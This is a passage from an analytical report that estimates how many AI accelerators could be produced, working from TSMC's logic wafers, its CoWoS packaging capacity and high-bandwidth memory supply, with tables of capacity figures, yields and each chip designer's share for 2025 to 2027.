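Because accelerators use such a small share of the wafers, a large error in their count would barely change the number left for other products. If the four designers had used 50% more wafers, or 570,000, the number left for everyone else would fall from 3.45 million to 3.26 million, a change of less than 6%. To notice the error, an analyst would have to know the wafer demand from phones, PCs and server processors to within a few percent. The extra 190,000 wafers would be enough for about 2.8 million B200s.

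A mistake in the estimate for Apple alone could account for much of that error. Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, a fifth of TSMC's revenue, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). At $20,000 a wafer, a 10% mistake in that figure would equal 120,000 wafers, nearly a third of what the four accelerator designers used.

TSMC has given investors one figure that can be used to check the accelerator estimate without assuming wafer prices. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue. If that means 17% to 19%, TSMC's accelerator revenue was $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chips used $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging, a total of $15.3 billion.

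Some of the difference exists because TSMC has other accelerator customers and sells other services. But the difference is large enough that it could also include a serious undercount. If $3.5 billion of it paid for 5 nm wafers that Epoch AI missed, the four designers would have used 200,000 more wafers than estimated, an error of just over 50%.

### Whether the 2026 shortage tightened the limit

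Phone makers and accelerator designers began competing for the same 3 nm wafers in 2026. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek already used 3 nm for phones. Nvidia's new Rubin accelerator, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPU v7 also use it, and Google was ordering the TPU v7 in much larger numbers.

TSMC's use of its 3 nm capacity rose from about 70% in early 2025 to about 100%, and sometimes more, late that year, partly because it delayed maintenance, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. The shortage continued into September, when Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that 2 nm wafers were scarce too. TSMC announced in October that it would build another 3 nm plant in Tainan, but it doesn't expect volume production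 there until the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. On those figures, an upper limit that assigns all 3 nm wafers to AI would be about 1.7 times AI's actual use in 2026 and about 1.2 times in 2027.

| Wafers | AI's share | Limit ÷ AI's use |
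|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm, 2025 | About 10% | About 10 |
| 3 nm, 2026 forecast | Just under 60% | About 1.7 |
| 3 nm, 2027 forecast | 86% | About 1.2 |

If the forecast is right, 3 nm wafers will limit AI hardware in 2027 about as tightly as packaging and memory did in 2025. The improvement is smaller for accelerators alone, because SemiAnalysis's shares for 2026 and 2027 also include processors and networking chips for AI data centers. SemiAnalysis also expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use 5 nm, to outsell Rubin in 2026, so a limit based on 3 nm wafers would leave out most of Nvidia's output that year. AMD makes the main computing dies of its MI400 on 2 nm, which accounted for 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter and needs its own price estimate.

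When TSMC's production lines are full, an analyst can work out from their capacity how many wafers it made, but not who received them. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 3 nm wafers for 2026, those 109,000 wafers could be used to make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, given enough memory and packaging. TSMC's factories would be just as full either way, and its 3 nm revenue might hardly change.

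Those figures equal about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure is less than half the central estimate for the B200, perhaps because SemiAnalysis includes the processors and networking chips that Rubin systems need, or assumes lower yields. The number of accelerators depends on both how many wafers go to AI and which designer gets them.

The estimate depends on the share of wafers allocated to accelerators. If TSMC makes 2 million 3 nm wafers in a year, close to its reported rate in the second quarter of 2026, and 45% to 60% of them are used for accelerators, the accelerator total is between 900,000 and 1.2 million wafers.

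| What the analyst knows | Possible accelerators |
|---|---|
| Only that accelerators took 45% to 60% | 5.8 to 16.4 million |
| That they took exactly 1 million wafers | 6.4 to 13.7 million |
| That Rubins and TPUs got 500,000 wafers each | About 10 million |

Even the last figure depends on yields, but most of the original range has gone.

The allocation can also change within a year. Chiam and colleagues expected phone demand to fall by a low double-digit percentage, which would free wafers for accelerators. CNAS found that TSMC was reserving capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. In March 2026 Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubins, and by September Amazon's chip division had obtained more 3 nm wafers, according to Chen's supply-chain sources.

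TSMC knows how many wafers each customer buys because it invoices them. Outsiders have to infer this from leaks, customers' accounts and estimates of how much packaging capacity each chip designer has booked.

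## Estimating output from advanced packaging capacity

TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines handle few phone or PC chips. An analyst can therefore estimate a year's output of accelerators from how many wafers the lines can process and how many accelerators fit on each wafer, without knowing how TSMC divided its logic wafers between Apple and Nvidia.

### How CoWoS joins the parts

An accelerator needs far more wires between its logic dies and its memory than an ordinary circuit board can carry. Each memory stack in a B300 has 1,024 data lines, and the chip has eight stacks. CoWoS runs those wires through an interposer, a thin base that sits under the dies and the memory. In outline, SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* gives these steps:

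1. Chipmakers produce the logic dies and memory stacks separately.
2. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, with fine wiring across each one and vertical connections through it.
3. TSMC places the dies and memory side by side on the interposers and bonds them through tiny solder bumps.
4. The assembly goes onto a package substrate, a larger base that connects to the circuit board.
5. The packager seals and tests the package and adds parts that carry heat away.

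TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls CoWoS a "chip-last" process because the interposer is made before any chip is attached to it. A "CoWoS wafer" in capacity figures is therefore a wafer of interposers, and the logic dies on it come from other wafers.

Epoch AI concludes that virtually all high-end accelerators are packaged with one of two versions of TSMC's CoWoS process. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon, which limits its size. TSMC developed CoWoS-L to get past that limit, using an organic interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Amazon's Trainium use CoWoS-S, according to Epoch AI. Intel, Samsung and Amkor had competing processes in 2024 and 2025, but none packaged accelerators on anything like TSMC's scale.

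### Working out 2025

The calculation is:

chips = wafers per month × months × utilization × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Utilization here means the fraction of capacity that accelerators take up. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Average capacity for 2025 is therefore halfway between the figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

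| Case | Monthly wafers, end of 2024 | Monthly wafers, end of 2025 | Monthly average | Wafers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35,000 | 65,000 | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| Middle | 37,500 | 70,000 | 53,750 | 645,000 |
| High | 40,000 | 75,000 | 57,500 | 690,000 |

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI estimates that size by adding up the areas of the logic dies and memory stacks, counting each stack as 11 × 11 mm. A Blackwell chip has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and eight stacks, which together cover 2,568 mm². With another 10% for gaps, the interposer has the area of a square about 53 mm on a side, and 16 such squares fit in a grid on the usable part of the wafer. An H200 has one logic die and six stacks, so its square is only about 41 mm on a side, and 29 fit on the wafer.

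Epoch AI's prices give a rough idea of the product mix. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000 and a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000. Its 2025 figures imply an average of about $14,800, so a little over half of the wafers were CoWoS-L. The example below puts Blackwell-size packages on 55% of the wafers and H200-size packages on the rest.

Epoch AI puts CoWoS-S yields at 95% to 99%, and the example uses 97%. For Blackwell it assumes 90%, higher than the 80% in the logic wafer calculation, because TSMC had fixed an early problem with CoWoS-L by late 2024.

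| Package | Wafers | Packages per wafer | Yield | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell size | 355,000 | 16 | 90% | 5.1 million |
| H200 size | 290,000 | 29 | 97% | 8.2 million |
| Total | 645,000 | | | 13.3 million |

The 13.3 million figure assumes that accelerators filled every packaging line all year, so it is an upper limit for this mix and capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used 87% of the capacity, which would lower the total to 11.5 million. That total is a best guess that depends on Epoch AI's sales figures.

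Two package sizes are too few to describe the real mix. AMD's accelerators have eight memory stacks, so treating them as H200-size overstates their number. Some of Google's TPUs are smaller than an H200, so the same assumption understates their number.

Even so, packaging capacity gives a much tighter upper limit on chip output than logic wafer supply does. TSMC's 5 nm wafers for 2025 could have supplied dies for 32 million B200s. At the same 80% packaging yield, its CoWoS lines could have packaged only about 8.3 million.

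### How package size and utilization change the answer

This table keeps the 645,000 wafers and the yields from the example and changes the other two inputs.

| Product mix | 100% utilization | 87% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H200 size | 18.1 million | 15.8 million | 13.6 million |
| 55% of wafers Blackwell size | 13.3 million | 11.5 million | 10.0 million |
| All Blackwell size | 9.3 million | 8.1 million | 7.0 million |

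The same number of wafers yields half as many chips at the largest package size as at the smallest. An analyst who knows the wafer count but misjudges the product mix could therefore be off by millions of chips.

The error is smaller in H100-equivalents (H100e), because larger packages hold more computing power. A Blackwell chip is worth roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100e. If every package had been Blackwell-size, the limit of 9.3 million chips would have equaled 21 to 23 million H100e, compared with about 18 million if every package had been an H200. Packaging capacity therefore gives a better estimate of the world's new computing power than of the number of new chips, at least across these two generations.

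Packages are still getting bigger. The industry measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 mm². In August 2026, TSMC's head of advanced packaging, Jun He, announced that 5.5-reticle packages were in volume production with yields above 98%, and a 14-reticle version is due in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). If the packages are square, a wafer fits nine 5.5-reticle packages but only two 14-reticle ones. If packages grew this much while the number of wafers doubled, the number of chips would not double and could even fall.

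### Who used the capacity in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 59% of the supply. It compares its figures for each designer with those of JP Morgan and Global Semi Research, another analyst firm.

| Designer | Epoch AI, 2025 | Others, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2024 | JP Morgan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | n/a | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| Google | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan) | 51,000 | 70,000 |
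| AMD | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 49,000 | 45,000 |

The two sets of estimates are within 10% of each other for Nvidia and AMD. For Google, JP Morgan's figures are 37% higher in 2024 and 19% higher in 2025. JP Morgan labels this category Broadcom, so its figures may include chips that Broadcom makes for other companies, such as Meta. JP Morgan hasn't published its method, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap those chips explain.

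Amazon's wafer use is harder to estimate. Subtracting the other three designers' wafers from Epoch AI's total leaves roughly 48,000 for Amazon. Epoch AI's component model assumes sales of 1.09 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, or about 23 per wafer. But Epoch AI's separate sales documentation gave a total of about 2 million for the year. At the same rate, the extra 900,000 chips would have needed about 40,000 more wafers.

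Packaging capacity can't show which figure is right, because about 84,000 wafers remain after the four designers' share, enough for the missing Trainium2s. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, posted on the industry site SemiWiki around the end of 2024, slightly supports the higher figure. It forecast that Amazon's partners Marvell and Alchip would account for 11% of 2025 demand, or about 71,000 wafers, though Marvell also works for other companies.

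The 84,000 wafers would be enough for about 1.7 million chips at the example's mix, and some may have gone into accelerators designed by Meta, Microsoft or Tesla. Epoch AI estimates a near-zero chance that the four designers used more than the year's whole supply, so some wafers were probably left over, but that estimate depends on the accuracy of the capacity figures.

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' share of capacity was highest in the last quarter of 2024 (98%) and the first quarter of 2025 (99%), then fell to around 85%. The wafer figures here are these shares multiplied by monthly capacity, which grew steadily from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers.

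| Quarter of 2025 | Supply | Share used | Wafers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 125,000 | 99% | 123,000 |
| Second | 149,000 | 83% | 124,000 |
| Third | 173,000 | 86% | 149,000 |
| Fourth | 198,000 | 84% | 166,000 |

The designers used almost the same number of wafers in the second quarter as in the first. Their share fell because estimated supply grew by 24,000 wafers, an increase that came from Epoch AI's assumption of smooth growth. If TSMC's actual capacity in the second quarter had been 130,000 wafers, the share would have been 95%, and the shortage would have seemed to continue.

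Epoch AI cites industry reports that support some easing of packaging constraints. Inventories of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed scarce, so TSMC could have had idle lines and a shortage of Blackwell packaging at the same time. A single utilization figure would not show this. Epoch AI also warns that its first-quarter estimate is fragile, because the four designers used more capacity than existed in a meaningful share of its simulations.

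### How reliable the capacity figures are

The year-end ranges come from analysts and supply-chain reports. Nenni listed the same ranges and marked those for 2025 and 2026 as estimates. The figure for the end of 2025 was therefore a forecast made a year ahead, although Epoch AI also cites TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, to support it. SemiWiki is also one of the sources Epoch AI uses to check its shares for Nvidia, Google and AMD, so its agreement with those shares is weaker evidence than agreement from an analyst who had measured capacity separately.

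Later reports suggest that the forecast was a little low. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reported that TSMC's 2026 expansion would start from 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. If capacity was 77,500 wafers a month at the end of 2025, the year's total becomes 690,000 wafers, and the four designers' share falls from 87% to 81%.

The total depends more on when capacity grew during the year than on the range of year-end figures. If capacity stayed at 37,500 wafers a month until the end of June and then climbed steadily to 70,000, the total would be about 548,000 wafers. If all of the growth came in the first half instead, it would be about 743,000. These totals are 15% below and above the middle estimate, while using the low or high year-end figure changes that estimate by only 7%. The late-growth total is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that four designers used 561,000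 wafers, so either capacity grew earlier or the sales estimates are too high.

TSMC's published growth rates allow a loose check of analysts' capacity estimates. In May 2026, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or at least about 19-fold in five years. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it can't have been more than about 10,600 in 2022. Analysts' estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023 are consistent with that, but many other estimates would be too.

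A June 2025 forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, raises a different problem. It expected TSMC's capacity to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. That implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's middle figure. But DIGITIMES also expected the world's CoWoS and "CoWoS-like" capacity to grow by 48% to 1.313 million wafers in 2026, which implies 887,000 in 2025. TSMC's lines account for only 645,000 of those.

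The other 242,000 wafers would be at rival packagers. At the example's mix they could hold another 5 million accelerators, though few of the wafers probably held any. If TSMC had 90% of advanced packaging, as Akimitsu estimated, its rivals would have had only about 72,000 wafers. The "CoWoS-like" category may include lines that did not package accelerators or did only one stage of the work. A limit on world output based on TSMC alone holds only if its rivals packaged very few accelerators.

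### Capacity in late 2026

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 rose as the date approached. *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (TrendForce, 2024) reported that 90,000 wafers a month were expected. By March 2026, *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), from the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000. In June, *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (TrendForce, 2026) cited investors' estimates of 120,000 to 140,000.

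| Date of forecast | Source | Monthly wafers expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | TrendForce | 90,000 |
| Around the end of 2024 | Nenni | 90,000 to 110,000 |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 |
| March 2026 | Zeng | 125,000 |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000 to 140,000 |

Epoch AI's documentation still puts TSMC's advanced packaging capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026. The midpoint of that range implies a capacity of 1.02 million wafers for the year, while a year-end figure of 130,000 per month implies 1.2 million. The extra 180,000 wafers could hold about 2.8 million Blackwell-size packages at the 98% yield that TSMC now reports.

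Capacity is probably a better guide to output in 2026 than it was in late 2025, because TSMC has had more orders than it can fill. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. The CoWoS lines were still full in November. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report that the company might raise prices by up to 20%, which TSMC hasn't confirmed.

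The packaging shortage may not last. In August Jun He told an industry conference that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand, and he named memory and substrates as future bottlenecks. If packagers run out of either, some CoWoS lines will stand idle, and the upper limit calculated from packaging capacity will again be well above actual output.

### What happens as TSMC's share falls

The most detailed forecast for 2027 is DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (October 2026), which predicts 25.951 million units. Its growth rates imply the 2026 figures below.

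| | 2026 (implied) | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.7 million | 9.1 million | 18.2% |
| Google | 3.4 million | 8.0 million | 134% |
| All custom chips, including Google's | 7.2 million | 15.3 million | 110.9% |
| World total | 15.8 million | 26.0 million | 64.5% |

DIGITIMES's implied total for 2026 is within the packaging limit. If 1.2 million wafers yield an average of 15.7 good Blackwell-size packages each, TSMC could package 18.8 million chips, 19% more than that total.

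For 2027, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) rounds the total to 26 million and forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million, leaving 3.7 million for other packagers. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market chatter that TSMC's output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month that year. If monthly output climbs steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 over 2027, TSMC will process about 2 million wafers and will need just over 11 good accelerators from each to meet the forecast. A Blackwell-size package would allow 15.7 per wafer and a 5.5-reticle package 8.8, so the forecast is feasible if the average package is between those sizes.

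A smaller TSMC share changes what its capacity can tell an analyst. When TSMC packaged nearly every accelerator designed outside China, its limit was close to being the limit for all of them. To get a world total from TSMC's output in 2027, the analyst has to divide by its share:

world output = accelerators packaged by TSMC ÷ TSMC's share

If TSMC's output is 22.3 million accelerators, the total is 24.8 million at a TSMC share of 90% and 27.9 million at a share of 80%. Uncertainty in the share alone therefore shifts the estimate by about 3 million chips.

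Division also gives only an estimate. An upper limit requires adding the most that every other packager could produce, and those limits are loose. TrendForce cites an estimate that other packagers will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A full year of wafers at that rate could hold 9 to 11 million Blackwell-size packages, roughly two and a half to three times what DIGITIMES expects all of TSMC's rivals to produce in 2027.

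Much of that capacity will go to other products. TSMC gives accelerators priority, so makers of server processors are taking their orders to Amkor, ASE and ASE's subsidiary SPIL, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). As these orders move, TSMC's own lines become a better guide to accelerator output and its rivals' lines a worse one. But processors are not leaving TSMC entirely. Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors to raise AMD's use of TSMC's CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share.

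The formula doesn't fit Intel's competing process, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full-size interposer, so there is no CoWoS wafer to count. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) relays reports that some packaging orders have moved from TSMC to Intel's plants in Malaysia. Analysts noticed about $1.3 billion of HBM going to Malaysia, compared with less than $3 billion to Taiwan, and they believe only Intel can attach HBM at scale in Malaysia. If they are right, a count based on CoWoS already misses some chips.

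An estimate of Intel's output would have to start from substrates. Packaging with EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's EMIB technology, reportedly has a yield close to 90%, but the substrate maker Unimicron was still working toward an initial yield of about 50%. An analyst who applied TSMC's 98% yield to Intel's planned capacity would greatly overestimate Intel's output.

Rectangular panels will complicate the calculation further. A panel can hold large packages with less waste around the edge than a round wafer. *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* (Han, 2026) reports that Powertech, another Taiwanese packager, plans to start mass production on panels by mid-2027, with demand from AMD and Broadcom. TSMC aims to begin pilot production of its own version, CoPoS, at about the same time, with full production in 2028 or 2029. Combining panel and wafer output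 in one estimate will require the panels' dimensions and yields. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has put its suppliers under a gag order about CoPoS. Suppliers have been one of the main sources for the CoWoS figures.

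## Estimating output from high-bandwidth memory supply

New packaging methods at Intel and Powertech make CoWoS wafers a less complete measure of accelerator output, but nearly all accelerators still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An estimate based on HBM sales by the three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, therefore includes accelerators that a count of TSMC's packages would miss. It leaves out a few designs, such as Groq's, that keep their data in memory on the logic die.

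### Inferring the size of the market

The three suppliers don't consistently report how much HBM they sell. Epoch AI estimates the market from whichever supplier has disclosed the most useful figure for a quarter:

world HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of the market

The shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. SK Hynix builds HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. It told investors that HBM was 40% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024, so multiplying its DRAM revenue by 40% gives its HBM revenue. Micron disclosed its HBM revenue directly, reporting nearly $2 billion for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025.

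If Micron had 21% of the market, $2 billion would imply a world total of about $9.5 billion. At 19%, the total would be about $10.5 billion. SK Hynix is a safer starting point because its share is much larger. When a supplier has half the market, an error of two percentage points in its share changes the total by only about 4%.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in billions of dollars, are close to the published totals for each year:

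| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 | 18 (Micron) |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 | 35 (Micron), 36 (Goldman Sachs) |

Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against these totals as it built them, so the match is weak evidence that any one quarter is right. Estimates that were $1 billion too high in one quarter and $1 billion too low in the next would add up to the same total.

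### From dollars to accelerators

The number of accelerators that the memory could supply is:

chips = market value × packaging yield ÷ (price per GB × GB per chip)

In its study of the B200's cost, Epoch AI estimates that HBM3E, the memory generation in Nvidia's 2025 chips, costs $14 to $17 per GB, most likely $15. At $15 per GB, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 comes to 2.3 billion GB. The table shows how many chips of each model this memory could supply if all of it went into that model. It uses the same packaging yields as the CoWoS estimate, 97% for the H100 and H200 and 90% for Blackwell.

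| Chip | Memory | Memory cost per chip | Most chips | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $1,200 | 28.3 million | 28 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | $2,115 | 16.1 million | 16 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | $2,880 | 10.9 million | 25 to 27 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | $4,320 | 7.3 million | 17 to 18 million |

The H100 row is hypothetical, since Nvidia had mostly replaced that chip with the H200 by early 2025. But the range shows that a memory total is of little use without the product mix. Converting to H100e helps less here than it did with packaging, because a B300 has 50% more memory than a B200 but about the same 8-bit computing rate.

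Memory and packaging together give a better estimate than either alone. The packaging calculation for 2025 gave an upper limit of 13.3 million chips, 5.1 million of them Blackwell-size and 8.2 million H200-size. If half the Blackwell-size chips were B200s and half were B300s, and the rest had as much memory as an H200, that output would have needed about $38 billion of HBM. The HBM market was $35 billion, so the limit falls to about 12.2 million chips. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because Amazon's Trainium2 and many of Google's TPUs have less memory than an H200.

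The $15 price may also be too high. In December 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that an eight-layer stack of HBM3E had risen to around $300. The B200's eight stacks hold 24 GB each, so $300 a stack is $12.50 per GB. At $12.50, the 2025 market could have supplied 8.75 million B300s instead of 7.3 million.

### Which designers used the memory

Epoch AI's estimates of who used the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, are close to those of TrendForce:

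| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

Epoch AI's and TrendForce's estimates of each chip designer's share differ by at most three percentage points, but Epoch AI leaves twice as much memory without an identified user. In a $35 billion market, that is $3.5 billion of memory, compared with $1.75 billion for TrendForce.

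The four designers' combined share rose from 64% to 68% throughout 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth. Nvidia's newer chips needed much more memory, and US export controls had cut off most Chinese buyers. Nvidia's use nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the market about doubled.

A share of 97% leaves very little room for uncounted accelerators. The other 3% of the fourth-quarter market was worth about $340 million, enough memory for 70,000 B300s. Another 500,000 B300s missing from Epoch AI's count for that quarter would have needed $2.4 billion of memory, seven times that amount. Unlike logic wafers, HBM has almost no use outside accelerators, so the missing memory could not have gone to another large market.

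However, the 97% figure includes memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet put into chips. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU-related raw materials were HBM, which comes to roughly $1.4 billion. It assigns 70% of that to the fourth quarter, equal to about 9% of the quarter's HBM market. On those assumptions, about 88% of the quarter's HBM went into the four designers' chips.

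The share also depends on the assumed price of memory. Epoch AI calculates demand by multiplying each chip's gigabytes by a price, then divides the result by a market total that is already in dollars. If its price were 5% too high, the true fourth-quarter share would be 92%. Epoch AI puts the probability at about 5% that its estimate of the four designers' demand for the whole year exceeds the world's supply.

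### The unexplained memory of late 2024

In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four designers' chips accounted for about $4.85 billion of the $7.5 billion HBM market. The remaining $2.65 billion, about 36%, had no identified user. New US controls on HBM sales to China took effect at the end of that quarter, and Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling the memory.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, because Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks of that size. At $12 to $15 per GB, they would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would explain between half and two-thirds of the remainder. In the next quarter, the remainder fell to about $940 million, or 15% of the market.

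The remainder was not unusual as a percentage. The four designers used no more than 68% of the world's HBM in any quarter of 2024, so roughly a third was always unexplained. Chinese companies could still buy HBM legally for most of that time. The stockpiling is easier to see in dollars, because the unexplained amount rose from at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth. The fall in the remainder after the controls is more striking than either figure.

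Even that fall depends on when the designers used their memory. Epoch AI assumes a lag of eight weeks between packaging and sale, the bottom of its range of 8 to 16 weeks. If $500 million of the memory it assigns to early 2025 had been used in late 2024, the remainder would have fallen from 29% to 22%, instead of from 36% to 15%. The total for the two quarters combined would not change, which is why Epoch AI trusts its annual remainders more than its quarterly ones.

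An error in the product mix would matter less. Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 and the H200, and Epoch AI estimates that H200s made up about 55% of the two chips' shipments in that quarter. If the real share was 75%, Nvidia used roughly $200 million more HBM than Epoch AI estimates, which is too little to explain a gap of $2.65 billion.

The case is good evidence that a remainder can reflect a real event. The amount was large, an outside report identified a buyer, and the remainder shrank when that buyer lost access. But no one could have identified China from the remainder alone, because purchases by Microsoft or Meta, or stockpiles at packaging firms, would have looked the same. Even after subtracting Samsung's December shipments, $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion has no confirmed explanation.

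The remainder was not evidence of smuggling either, since companies were buying memory stacks while it was still legal, before the controls took effect. It also can't show how many accelerators Chinese companies made, because they could store the stacks for later.

### Memory limits on Huawei's output

For Huawei and other Chinese designers, that stockpile became one of the main limits on production. The most chips they could make over a period is:

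chips = (stockpile + new imports + Chinese production) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

The Ascend 910C has eight stacks, twice as many as the 910B. Before packaging losses, Samsung's 7 million stacks were therefore enough for 1.75 million 910Bs or 875,000 910Cs.

Production estimates are roughly consistent with that limit. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Huawei has produced about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. Those chips would have needed 7.6 million stacks, slightly more than Samsung's December shipments. Huawei could have covered the difference with memory it bought earlier in 2024.

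But other Chinese companies also used China's supply of high-bandwidth memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon have together sold about a million accelerators. If each accelerator used four stacks, these companies would have needed another 4 million stacks, though some of their chips use other kinds of memory. Anyone calculating a limit for Huawei alone has to guess how the companies divided the supply.

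By late 2026, a shortage of memory was holding back Chinese chip production. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Chinese firms have also sought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Those imports ease the shortage by an unknown amount, because neither customs data nor the suppliers' accounts would show that the memory ended up in China.

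CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could loosen the memory constraint further. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put the usable share of its output at as little as 20%. Popa gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and reports that CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of December.

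Estimates depend heavily on yield. If CXMT started production of 1 million stacks and each accelerator needed eight, a yield of 20% to 30% would supply 25,000 to 37,500 accelerators, while a yield of 70% would supply 87,500. An analyst who knew how many stacks CXMT had started, but assumed SK Hynix's yield, would overestimate Chinese output by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5.

Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. The memory could have come from an undisclosed Chinese production line or from dies Huawei obtained abroad. A limit that counted only known Chinese producers would omit this memory and could therefore be too low.

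### Prices and memory sizes in 2026

Memory prices have changed so much that dollar sales are now a poor guide to the quantity sold. In May 2025, when Nvidia began negotiating for 2026, buyers had the advantage and early HBM3E prices were well below 2025 levels, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025). By December, Samsung and SK Hynix had raised their 2026 contract prices by about 20%, Asia Business Daily reported. The same memory delivered in 2026 could therefore have quite different prices depending on when the buyer signed.

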